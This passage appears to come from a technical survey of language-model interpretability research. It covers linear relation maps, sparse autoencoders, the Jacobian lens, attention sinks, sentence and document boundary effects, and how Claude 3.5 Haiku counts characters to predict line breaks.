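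Merullo, Smith and colleagues found in 2025 that frequency in the training text predicts much of the difference. They counted how often the two members of each pair, such as "France" and "Paris", occurred together in the training data of open models. A linear map consistently appeared once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo 1B. The stage of training at which the pairs co-occurred made little difference. A regression fitted to one model's maps also gave fairly good estimates of how often terms had appeared in another model's training data.

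This is some of the best evidence connecting pair counts to the hidden states of full-sized transformers, but it is still a correlation. Pairs that co-occur often also tend to be famous, and famous pairs appear in more varied sentences and have more regular names. Linear maps also appeared for some rarer relations, so a relation doesn't have to reach the thresholds to have one. To test whether frequent co-occurrence causes the linear maps, someone would have to add or remove co-occurrences for chosen relations and retrain the model, as Chiang and colleagues did with word2vec.

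The counts are also raw frequencies that aren't adjusted for chance, so the thresholds may measure how soon and how accurately a model learns a pair.

### Sparse autoencoders and curved shapes

Probes and linear maps only test for things that a researcher has thought of. A sparse autoencoder looks for structure without being given a list of concepts. It is a small network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. For a hidden state h, it calculates

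$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(hW),\qquad \hat h=zD$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of D is one direction, usually called a feature, and each entry of z is the amount of the corresponding feature to add. Training makes the rebuilt state ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Researchers then examine the texts that activate a feature and try to name it.

This suits concepts that are either present or absent, but a circle is harder to represent. Suppose the time of year is a point on a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary has four features, pointing at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A date at 30 degrees becomes 0.87 of the first feature plus 0.5 of the second. The reconstruction is perfect, but each feature is active for only half of the year, so someone who looked at the features one by one would find four seasonal detectors and miss the circle. If the circle were centred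 on (2, 2) instead of (0, 0), both coordinates would always be positive, so two features would be enough and both would be active all year.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested which of these happens in practice. They describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has shown that the curved shapes in real models meet the mathematical definition. They first built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. An autoencoder that could use about four features at a time often found a compact group of features for each shape. With more features available, it spread every shape redundantly across many features.

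They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. For shapes such as the days of the week, temperatures and years, reconstructing the shape well took far more features than the shape has dimensions. Many features responded to only part of the shape, and several covered the same part. Some of the features for years responded to a particular decade, and others to all years ending in the same digit.

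The features as a group preserve the shape, but it is almost impossible to see in any one of them. This may explain why autoencoders trained twice on the same data often produce different features, since a circle can be divided into features in many ways. It also explains why pushing a hidden state along a single feature often gives poor results. In the earlier example of the seasons, winter was at (0.63, 0) and summer at (−0.63, 0). The straight line between them passes through (0, 0), which doesn't correspond to any time of year. A path between them stays among meaningful states only if it follows the circle through spring or autumn.

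Bhalla and colleagues moved between average hidden states, for example from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday. The probabilities of the corresponding outputs changed smoothly, so these regions of the space affect what the model predicts. This is stronger evidence than a plot, but it doesn't show which calculation uses the shape.

Engels and colleagues had earlier found circles for days and months by grouping autoencoder features that point in similar directions. In a small test with nine features from three shapes, Bhalla and colleagues found that similarity of direction did not recover the groups. They succeeded by looking at which features become active together and which exclude each other. Their method recovered known shapes, such as those for temperature and colour, and found one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. They regard it as a workaround,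 because many features respond to several things at once.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens is a simpler way to interpret a hidden state from a middle layer. It multiplies the state by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the final state, and gives a list of words. But it assumes that middle layers use the same directions as the last one.

Intermediate states may not represent words in the same way as the final state, so the logit lens can give a misleading result. In the toy model of "river bank", "flooded" had the output vector (1, 0) and "account" had (0, 1). Suppose the layers after a certain point swap the two numbers. A state of (0.2, 0.9) at that point would look like "account" through the logit lens, but the later layers would turn it into (0.9, 0.2), which favours "flooded".

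*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits series, introduces the Jacobian lens to correct for this. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in an output changes when one slightly changes each number in an input. Here the input is the hidden state h at layer ℓ and position t, and the output is the final hidden state at the same position or any later one, t′:

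$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix, J, for each layer. W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model usually applies before W_U. If the later layers did nothing, J would be a multiple of the identity matrix. The rescaling would remove the constant factor, leaving the logit lens.

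Because the average includes later positions, the lens also shows words that a state makes more likely later in the text. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model was counting, the lens showed words like "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. This fits the description of a hidden state as a record of the text so far. It also means the words the lens shows don't define the token at that position.

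The method can only name concepts that have a token of their own, although the paper describes extensions for longer phrases. Its results are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. There are more lens directions than dimensions, so many different combinations of them can produce the same hidden state. Averaging also hides information that the model uses differently in different contexts. If a direction makes "flooded" more likely in half of the prompts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens misses it.

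### Right angles from random categories

All these methods can find structure that has little to do with what a model learned. The clearest example is the right angles between a category and its parent, which critics produced without any real categories.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reruns the code of Park and colleagues in three separate tests. The first replaces animals and plants with five nonsense categories, each a list of around a hundred unrelated objects. The second uses emotions, where "joy" and "sadness" are opposites and neither contains the other. The third keeps the animals but replaces Gemma's unembedding matrix with random numbers. All three tests produce right angles much like the original ones.

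They attribute this to whitening, which rescales the space so that the unembedding vectors vary equally in every direction. Whitening gives Park and colleagues the coordinates their proof requires, but it also pushes the vectors of different tokens closer to right angles with each other, which lets invented categories pass the test too.

Suppose six token vectors, a to f, have length 1 and are all at right angles. We call a, b and c "bleggs" and say that a is a special kind of blegg called a "lant". The vector for "blegg" is the average of its three members, and the vector for "lant" is just a. The dot product that should be zero is

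$$\frac{a+b+c}{3}\cdot\left(a-\frac{a+b+c}{3}\right)=\frac13-\frac13=0$$

The right angle is exact, though the category means nothing. (The critics' own example adds the members instead of averaging them, in which case this particular angle is no longer 90 degrees.)

Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't put all of them at right angles to each other. But in 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02, which puts the angle within one or two degrees of 90. The finding that related categories form the corners of a simplex, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron, is also expected, because nearly any small set of points does that in so many dimensions.

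The method puts the vectors for "joy" and "sadness" at right angles. The critics consider this result especially damaging because they expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The distributional hypothesis instead predicts similar vectors for opposites like "hot" and "cold". On either view the vectors for "joy" and "sadness" should be related, so the method has lost information about how the two words relate.

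The critique leaves open whether trained models encode hierarchies, because it compares plots by eye and doesn't account for the results of Nava and Wyart's shuffling tests. But a right angle that also appears with nonsense categories and an untrained matrix can't by itself be evidence of what the model learned in training.

### A circle of months and sums in base 10

The circle of months is more likely to be real, since it keeps the months in the right order and several teams have found it. It also seems useful, because a model could find the month six months after August by going halfway round the circle to February. Small transformers trained only on this kind of arithmetic use circles. Engels and colleagues concluded from interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that large models also use their circles of days and months for it.

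In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and only then converting 14 into February. It uses the same mechanism for days of the week, hours of the day and ordinary sums.

To find where this happens, the researchers trained a small set of directions for each task. For months there were at most eight, stored as the columns of a matrix R. They then replaced only the part of the hidden state that lies along these directions:

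$$h=h_o+R\,(R^{\top}h_c-R^{\top}h_o)$$

where h_o comes from the original prompt and h_c from a second one. If the directions contain the starting month, copying that part from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. Just before the feed-forward network in layer 18, this worked in nearly every case. Just after it, the success rate dropped by about 80 points, which suggests that the network had already combined the month with the number.

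At that point, the months did not form a reliable circle at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. A circle for the answer appeared only in layers 22 to 25. In all the layers, the months formed a circle at the position of the word "August", where one would normally look for it.

The researchers then copied the result from the month task into an ordinary sum. When they copied it from "six months after August", the model tended to output 14. It distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March. The copying produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases and never made the model name a month. When the model answered a month question wrongly, it had often computed the correct sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October, but failed to convert it into a month.

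When adding, the model represents the sum by its position on several circles, which are different from the circle of months and repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. The intervention sometimes made the model output 114 instead of 14, which fits this account because the two numbers have the same position on all six circles.

Accuracy on ordinary sums depends mostly on 28 of the neurons in that feed-forward network, about 0.2% of them. Switching off these 28 reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others reduced it only to 86%.

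Interventions can also give misleading results. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that a trained set of directions can change a model's output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. This is less of a concern for the result from Feucht and colleagues, because probes they fitted only to ordinary sums also changed the answers about months, days and hours. But they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to get this effect, so other parts of the hidden state probably matter too.

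The two studies of calendar arithmetic conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Moving the representation of "August" along the circle, at that word's position in the text, changes the month the calculation starts from, so it should change the answer even if the model then adds in base 10. The last layers may also use the circle to represent the month they are about to output. Feucht and colleagues didn't examine how the model turns 14 into February, and they studied only one model and one kind of question. A model might use the circle more directly to answer a question like "How many months are there between July and September?"

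## Measurements at boundary tokens in trained models

Unlike a word such as "August", the end-of-document token has no meaning for its hidden state to represent apart from its place in the training text, so researchers look for its effect in how a model processes the tokens around it. They have made similar measurements at the first token of a sequence and at the ends of sentences.

### A feature for the end of a document

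GPT-2 small seems to have a feature for its end-of-text token. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues the features of sparse autoencoders, lists it among 24,576 features of the hidden states halfway through the model's 12 layers. One language model labelled it "instances of the end-of-text token, indicating document boundaries or separations", but another had labelled it "numeric values".

The feature is active on 1.584% of tokens, or about one in 63. If it responded only to markers between documents, those documents would average 63 tokens, which is very short for web pages. Even an extra marker at the start of every 128-token sample would account for only 0.78% of tokens. The feature therefore probably responds to other tokens too. It makes rows of asterisks, rows of dashes and the word "NOTE" more likely to come next, which fits a more general feature for breaks in a text.

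A feature that responded only to the boundary marker would be weak evidence that the model keeps track of documents. The marker's embedding is part of the residual stream at its position, so the hidden state there differs from those at other tokens even in an untrained model. A feature that stayed active on the tokens after the marker would be stronger evidence.

### Unrelated text before the marker

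A direct test would compare a model's predictions for a document on its own with its predictions for the same document preceded by unrelated text and a boundary token. If the model completely ignored the text before the token, the two sets of predictions would be identical.

There seems to be no published test, on a current model, of how far an unrelated document changes the predictions with the marker in place. Zhao and colleagues came closest with their 1.3-billion-parameter models, in which an unrelated document kept about half of the attention even after the marker. They repeated the measurement with 512 unrelated tokens instead of 256, and on Wikipedia and code separately. Among the models trained without a document mask, those trained on similar documents tended to give the unrelated text the least attention. But this part of the study measured only attention, which can't replace a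 test of predictions because the figures include the attention sink at the start of the sequence.

### Why attention needs somewhere to go

Softmax makes each token's attention weights add up to 1, so an attention head can't give every token a weight of zero. Even if no earlier token is relevant, the head still adds a weighted average of value vectors to the hidden state. This average is small if most of the weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

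Suppose all the value vectors point the same way, with length 1 for ordinary tokens and 0.1 for the first token. A head that attends only to ordinary tokens adds a vector of length 1. A head that puts 90% of its attention weight on the first token and the rest on ordinary tokens adds a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, by Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token, a special token at the beginning of the input. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest, so the head changes the hidden state a lot after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere.

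The first token suits this role because the causal mask lets every later token attend to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) points out that the first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state contains nothing from the rest of the text. The model can thus learn to process it the same way whatever follows.

The first token's hidden state is also unusually large. In GPT-2 small, one of its 768 numbers reaches about 3,000, roughly a hundred times the values at later positions. Researchers call such values massive activations. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that the first token's keys and values are nevertheless shorter than those of other tokens. Its attention score is high because the angle between its key and the query is small. For example, with a query of length 10, a key of length 2 and a cosine of 0.9 give a score of 10 × 2 × 0.9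 = 18, while a key of length 10 and a cosine of −0.1 give −10.

### How GPT-2 builds its sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced this process in the smallest GPT-2. The model adds a learned constant vector b, the query bias, to every query, which splits the score into two parts:

$$(q_i+b)\cdot k_j=q_i\cdot k_j+b\cdot k_j$$

The second part doesn't depend on token i, so it raises or lowers the score of token j equally for all later tokens. The feed-forward network in the first layer turns the vector for position 1 into a few very large numbers. The key matrices in later layers then turn those numbers into a key that points in nearly the same direction as b.

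The researchers tested this on 300 texts from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the share of attention that tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first position, averaged over most layers. If attention were spread evenly, the first position would receive 3.4%.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
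| None | 56.3% |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 56.1% |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 1.7% |
| Query biases removed | 25.1% |
| All feed-forward networks skipped | 28.3% |
| Three key-matrix columns for the largest numbers set to zero | 36.7% |
| Three random key-matrix columns set to zero | 56.3% |

GPT-2's sink therefore depends on the position vector and hardly at all on which token comes first. It forms at the start of the sequence, even if the sequence begins in the middle of a book. If a document begins at position 500, its first token gets the vector for that position, so this mechanism doesn't turn the token into a sink.

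Many models have attention sinks without the query biases or learned position vectors that this mechanism relies on, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different designs must produce sinks in different ways.

### The over-mixing account

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks are useful because they prevent over-mixing. Attention averages information from different tokens, and repeated averaging makes their hidden states more alike. If each layer replaced a token's vector with the average of that vector and the first token's, the difference between the two would halve at every layer and shrink to about a thousandth of its original size after ten layers. Real transformers add the attention output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, which slows the mixing.

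The researchers derive a limit on how much a small change to token i can affect token j after L layers:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\le C^L\sum_{\text{paths }i\to j}\bar a^{(L)}\cdots\bar a^{(1)}$$

A path runs from token i to token j, and at each layer it either moves to a later token or stays in place. Each ā is the attention weight for that step, summed over the heads, with an extra term for staying in place. C limits how much any layer can amplify a change. If a sink takes 80% of the attention, the weights between the other tokens shrink to about a fifth of their size, and a path with two steps between different tokens contributes about a twenty-fifth as much. The formula gives only an upper limit, and its derivation ignores how the change to token i would alter the attention weights.

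To test the idea, the researchers changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and measured how the hidden states changed. The effect spread much further when they left out the start token. But Gemma normally receives a start token, so removing it also makes the input unfamiliar, which could disturb the hidden states for other reasons.

The account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer sequences. Models with 120 million parameters had almost no sinks when trained on 128-token sequences, and many more when trained on longer ones. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the researchers counted the heads that gave the start token more than 80% of their attention on average. These made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one.

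Both results fit the prediction, but they don't show that over-mixing is the cause. Larger models have more heads, which may be more specialized and so not be useful for most tokens. The two explanations overlap, because a head that adds almost nothing to a hidden state also mixes almost nothing into it.

### Start tokens inside a packed sequence

Some developers put a start token in front of every document, so a packed sequence contains several. To see whether these tokens affect the sink, Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models on 30 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048. They counted the heads that gave the first position of a test sequence more than 30% of their attention on average. Some versions had a "fixed" start token, which came first in every training sequence and which all later tokens could attend to, even with a document mask.

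| Training | Special token first in the test | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, marker between documents | Yes | 65.1% | 2.69 |
| Causal mask, marker between documents | No | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| Causal mask, fixed start token | Yes | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| Causal mask, fixed start token | No | 0.1% | 7.56 |
| Document mask, end marker only | No | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| Document mask, start token before each document | Yes | 83.3% | 2.67 |
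| Document mask, start token before each document | No | 50.2% | 2.68 |
| Document mask, fixed start token | Yes | 90.6% | 2.67 |
| Document mask, fixed start token | No | 0.0% | 7.78 |

With a causal mask and markers only between documents, the sink was equally common whether the test text began with a marker or an ordinary word, because these models had learned to use whichever token came first. The models trained with a fixed start token formed the sink only at that token, and without it they had no sink and predicted very badly. A loss of 7.56 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,900, compared with 15 for a loss of 2.69.

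With a document mask, the first token of each document can attend only to itself, just like the first token of a sequence. If the model uses rotary position encoding, its computation is the same in both cases, so a token that would become a sink at the start of a sequence also becomes one at the start of a document. The start token then both marks the document's beginning and absorbs spare attention.

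The researchers measured attention only to the first position of each test sequence. In a model with a causal mask, a start token in the middle of a sequence might attract attention from the tokens after it, or the sink might stay at the first position.

### Sentence boundaries in the hidden states

More is known about the ends of sentences. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, measured how far back in a text the hidden states of GPT-2 small depend on individual words. They swapped one word in a text for another and recorded how much each number in the later hidden states changed. Averaged over many swaps, the change at a distance of Δ words gives an integration window, which they scaled to 1 at distance zero and fitted with

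$$\theta(\Delta)\approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a}+(1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}$$

The first term has a long tail, and the second falls quickly. The first term's weight, c, rose from 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11. With the typical b for each layer, the second term falls by a factor of about 80 per word in layer 2 but only two in layer 6. Deeper layers therefore use longer stretches of text.

To see whether these windows follow sentence boundaries, the researchers joined five unrelated 12-word sentences and removed all punctuation and capital letters. They compared how much later words were affected by swapping the first word of a sentence and by swapping the word just before it, at equal distances. The difference is zero if only distance matters, but the first word has more influence if the model makes less use of earlier sentences.

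The median difference rose from 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12. It also increased with depth in LLaMA and in RoBERTa, which attends in both directions, but stayed near zero in an untrained model. The size of 0.074 is hard to interpret because the measure adds up changes in the model's internal numbers, but the rise shows that the later layers respond to sentence boundaries even without punctuation.

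The effect also appeared with sentences of 8 or 36 words and with noun phrases. It was somewhat smaller in natural paragraphs, where one sentence often helps to predict the next. Paragraph boundaries had no stronger effect than sentence boundaries, but the paragraphs in this test came from ChatGPT, and the topic didn't always change between them.

### What a full stop changes

In *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, Liu and Ding (2025) measured how sentence boundaries affect a model's predictions rather than its hidden states. They had GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 1.5B, an open model from Alibaba, predict the next word after 100 words of an article. They then removed, shuffled or randomly replaced all but the last few words.

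They compared the two predictions, N with the full text and M with the altered text, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(N,M)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(N\,\|\,A)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,A)$$

Here A is the average of the two predictions, and KL is the average log-ratio of the probabilities in its first argument to those in its second. The divergence is zero for identical predictions and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. In the toy model, "flooded" was 65% probable after "river bank" and 35% after "savings bank". The divergence between those predictions is 0.046.

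As the intact part grew longer, the divergence fell gradually, dropped sharply when the intact part reached back past the start of the current sentence, and then changed little. The researchers defined the boundary effect as how far this drop exceeded what a smooth curve would predict, and they report it in plots. The effect appeared in both models, in English and Chinese, but not in a GPT-2 with random weights. It was about as strong in Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, and in texts of 1,000 words.

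The effect almost disappeared when the researchers removed the last punctuation mark, but it weakened much less when they made the sentences meaningless by replacing nouns and verbs. They conclude that the models rely mainly on punctuation to decide how much earlier text to use.

Commas before words like "and" and "but" had an effect in Chinese for both models. In English the effect was weak in Qwen2.5 and absent in GPT-2. The researchers suggest this is because commas are more often followed by a complete sentence in Chinese. A hundred Chinese speakers who continued similar texts also showed a boundary effect at the ends of sentences, though it was weaker than in the models.

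This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that hidden states follow sentence boundaries without any punctuation, but differences between the tests could explain it. Skrill and Norman-Haignere removed every punctuation mark and joined unrelated sentences, so a change of subject could reveal the boundary. Liu and Ding removed one mark from an ordinary article. In a text with full stops everywhere else, a missing one is evidence that the sentence continues. Hidden states may also contain information about a boundary that has little effect on the model's prediction of the next word.

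### Removing everything before a boundary

The closest test on current models comes from an independent researcher. Vegeto (2026), in *Right Reset*, removes all the text before a chosen point and runs the model again on the next 24 tokens. The score for that point is the average cosine between the old and new hidden states:

$$R=\frac{1}{23}\sum_{q=2}^{24}\cos\bigl(h_q,\tilde h_q\bigr)$$

where h_q is the state of the q-th token after the cut in the full text, and h̃_q its state without the earlier text. The sum leaves out the token just after the cut. A high score means that the earlier text made little difference.

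Vegeto joined three to six short records on similar topics, such as medical abstracts, with only a space between them. A program then split the text where scores were high. With Qwen3 4B, this recovered 47.7% of the 276 records almost intact. A method based on changes in meaning recovered 25.9%, and the best measure that didn't remove any text, taken from the same layer of Qwen, recovered 19.0%.

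A version of Qwen3 4B trained to follow instructions recovered 3.1% of the boundaries when asked for them directly. Its input included only 96 tokens on either side of each point, so this figure may understate its ability.

In a second test, on novels and technical texts, Vegeto compared the chosen cuts with other possible ones in six models. Removing the earlier text changed the predictions less at the chosen cuts, with an average difference in KL of 0.44 for Qwen3.5 9B and 0.45 for Gemma 4 E4B, both from 2026. The difference for GPT-2 was 1.01, but this is harder to interpret because the shortened text keeps its old position numbers. No token then has GPT-2's vector for position 1, and part of the change in predictions may come from losing the attention sink.

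These texts had no end-of-document tokens, so the method measures how much a passage depends on what came before, not how the model responds to such a token. Dependence can be low even if the model doesn't detect a boundary. The first sentence of an abstract usually introduces its subject from scratch, so a model can process it in much the same way with or without the previous abstract.

### From a boundary to a document's identity

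Boundaries affect how trained models process text, but a model could produce all of these results without recording in its hidden states which document a token belongs to. Suppose a sequence contains a recipe, a court judgment and a second recipe, with a marker after each. To ignore the earlier documents, the model only has to distinguish tokens before the latest marker from those after it. It could use the same representation of "a new document has started" for the judgment and the second recipe.

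A test for document identity could compare pairs of tokens from the same document with pairs from different documents, matched for subject and for the distance between the tokens. If a linear probe could distinguish the two kinds of pair, researchers could change the part of the hidden state that the probe uses and check whether the model then used text from the other document. They would also have to control for style, since a 2026 study found that probes for who is speaking respond more to a passage's style than to its role tag.

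## Measurements of lines, paragraphs and document structure

Source code, emails and court judgments often have a fixed line width, so a new line starts whenever the next word would go past the limit. To predict these breaks, a language model needs the number of characters in the current line, but its input contains only token numbers. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) followed, almost from start to finish, the calculation that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, uses to predict line breaks.

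The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths of 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the correct breaks with high probability at every width. In the main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the line has to end before it.

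### Counting characters

The model starts counting the characters in a line in its first layer. Each token's embedding contains information about the token's length, which averages about four characters, and several attention heads combine this information along the line. One head attends to the last line break for roughly the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the break, its output indicates a count of about 16 characters (4 tokens × 4 characters). Once none of its attention reaches the break, about 12 tokens (4 + 8) must have passed, and its output indicates about 48 characters. The head also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

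Each head estimates the count only roughly, but the heads' outputs switch at different points in the line. The combined output of five heads in the first layer accounts for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

To see how the model represents the character count, the researchers averaged the early hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a curve similar to a helix, and six principal components capture 95% of their variation. They also found ten features, each active along part of the curve. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises.

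The counts lie along a curve, but a linear probe alone might have suggested a straight line, because it predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, accounting for 98.5% of the variation. A straight line with 150 clearly separated points would need some very long vectors, and the model's rescaling steps would push those points close together again. A curve can keep the points apart without making any vector much longer than the others.

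The mathematics is close to that of the circle of months. If the counts form a loop and each should resemble only its neighbours, the strongest waves again give a rippled curve, much like Haiku's. Word-pair counts can't produce this curve directly, though, because a count of 42 characters is not a token and has no row in M*. Similar shapes can therefore come from co-occurrence or from a calculation the model has learned.

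### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku represents the line width on a second curve at the line-break tokens. Attention heads then rotate one curve to compare it with the other.

A simplified version uses a circle and two degrees per character. A count of 42 is then at 84 degrees and a width of 50 at 100 degrees. If a head rotates every count forward by 16 degrees, the dot product for count i and width w is

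$$\cos\bigl(2^\circ\times(w-i-8)\bigr)$$

The dot product is highest when exactly eight characters remain, whatever the line width, so the head attends most to the line break at that point. If each quantity were represented by a single number, the dot product would be the character count times the line width, which would keep growing along the line instead of peaking near the end.

The peak in the simplified version is too broad to be much use, because the dot product is still 0.96 when no characters remain. Adding a second circle that turns five times as fast narrows the peak. The average of the two dot products is 1 with eight characters left and 0.57 with none. It rises again to 0.65 with 44 characters left, because the fast circle has completed a full turn. Gurnee and colleagues found secondary peaks of this kind, which they call ringing, in Haiku. The softmax in the attention step limits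 the harm they do.

One such head isn't enough for Haiku either, because the first head examined gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Two other heads in the same layer use different rotations and are most sensitive in other ranges. Together, the three outputs form a curve on which each number of remaining characters has a distinct position.

### Checking the next word

Near the end of the network, the hidden states contain the number of characters left and the length of the likely next word, in directions nearly at right angles. In the example, these are 8 and 10. A linear function can subtract the second from the first and get −2, so the word doesn't fit.

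The researchers derived such a function from average hidden states and applied it to real text. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning that it ranks a random position before a line break above a random position elsewhere 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word. The model also has features that activate only when the next word is too long for the line, and others that activate when it just fits.

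### Interventions on the line count

The strongest evidence is for the character count. When the researchers removed the directions that carry it from one early layer, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the count in the "aluminum" example with another count c:

$$h'=h-\mu_{42}+\mu_c$$

Here μ_c is the average hidden state for count c. Making this change in only the six main dimensions, in three early layers and at the last two tokens, changed whether Haiku predicted a line break. The same two experiments on the number of characters left gave similar results.

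The main evidence for the rotation is the heads' weights, which line up each count with a slightly larger width. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. In a further test, inserting "@@" into the prose example drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. Most of the 180 two-character strings that the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. Strings that diverted more of the heads' attention also tended to change the prediction more.

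The evidence for the last step is weaker, because the interventions on hidden states changed the count and the space left but not the length of the next word. The study also does not establish how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, for example by using the longest one or a running average, or how it handles words with more than one token.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B for the same task by bringing its representation of the character count closer to an ideal helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. This reduced its average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary fine-tuning on the task reduced it to 4.6. When the model had at least five earlier lines to go by, the two methods performed about equally well.

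This supports the link between the helix and line breaking in a second model. However, copying the improved geometry into the original model did not recover the gain, so a cleaner count is not sufficient by itself and the training must have changed something else too.

### Decoding the next paragraph

Paragraphs have no fixed length, so a model can't find their ends by counting. A blank line usually marks the break, and the hidden state at that token has to help predict the next paragraph. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the next paragraph they could recover from that hidden state.

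The researchers used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small Meta model, and texts that it had written. Their first decoder copies the hidden states at the blank line into the same model, with nothing else in the prompt, and lets the model continue writing. The second is a linear map from the model's last 12 layers to a vector of 1,024 numbers, which a separate program called SONAR turns into text. The researchers compared each decoder's output with the paragraph Llama had written, using the cosine between vectors that represent the two texts.

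| Source of the reconstructed paragraph | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Hidden states copied into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Hidden states translated by the linear map | 0.55 |
| Full preceding text | 0.82 |
| The paragraph itself, encoded and decoded by SONAR | 0.94 |

The hidden states were thus about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens. Another language model judged 76% of the linear map's paragraphs to be at least in a related subject area, compared with 51% of paragraphs written from the first ten tokens. Details were much harder to recover, and only 3% of the linear map's paragraphs and 15% of those from copied states shared details with some supporting facts.

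Part of this score may reflect the subject of the whole text rather than anything specific to the next paragraph. A hidden state contains information about the text so far, and a text about migraines will probably continue to be about migraines. The blank prompt contains no information about the subject, so it is a weak baseline. A better baseline would use another paragraph from the same text.

The researchers partly addressed this with texts in which the topic changed at the break, for example from blockchain to Mayan architecture. They copied hidden states of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, from different positions in these texts and compared the resulting paragraphs with the second topic. The average similarity over 20 pairs of topics was 0.12 for states copied from before the blank line, 0.48 for those at the blank line and 0.65 for those after it. The hidden state at the break therefore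 contains some information specific to the next paragraph.

A follow-up experiment replaced earlier tokens with a blank line. Five tokens before the real break, this raised the similarity to the second paragraph from the usual 0.12 to 0.45. A blank line can therefore make information about the next topic appear earlier, although the effect varied a lot between positions.

These results are weak evidence for a plan of the whole document. If the model had computed the second paragraph in advance, the decoder might have found more of it before the paragraph break. The prompts asked for both topics, so the model could retrieve the second one from the prompt when needed. When the researchers tried to decode an outline of the whole text from the token after the prompt, 24% of the outlines contained even minimal matching detail, compared with 57% of the paragraphs decoded using the linear map.

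A decoder could also miss a plan that is spread over many tokens or that a linear map can't recover. Pochinkov and colleagues define a plan broadly, as any decodable information about future text. But someone who reads "Dear Sir or" can predict "Madam" without having planned it. The researchers leave open how much the information they decoded contributes to what the model writes.

### Headings and paragraphs

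Longer documents also have a hierarchy, with paragraphs inside sections and sections inside chapters. In *Document Structure in Long-Document Transformers*, Buchmann, Eichler and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this hierarchy a linear probe can recover. They used 2,499 research papers and two models for long texts, LED and LongT5, whose encoders attend to the text in both directions.

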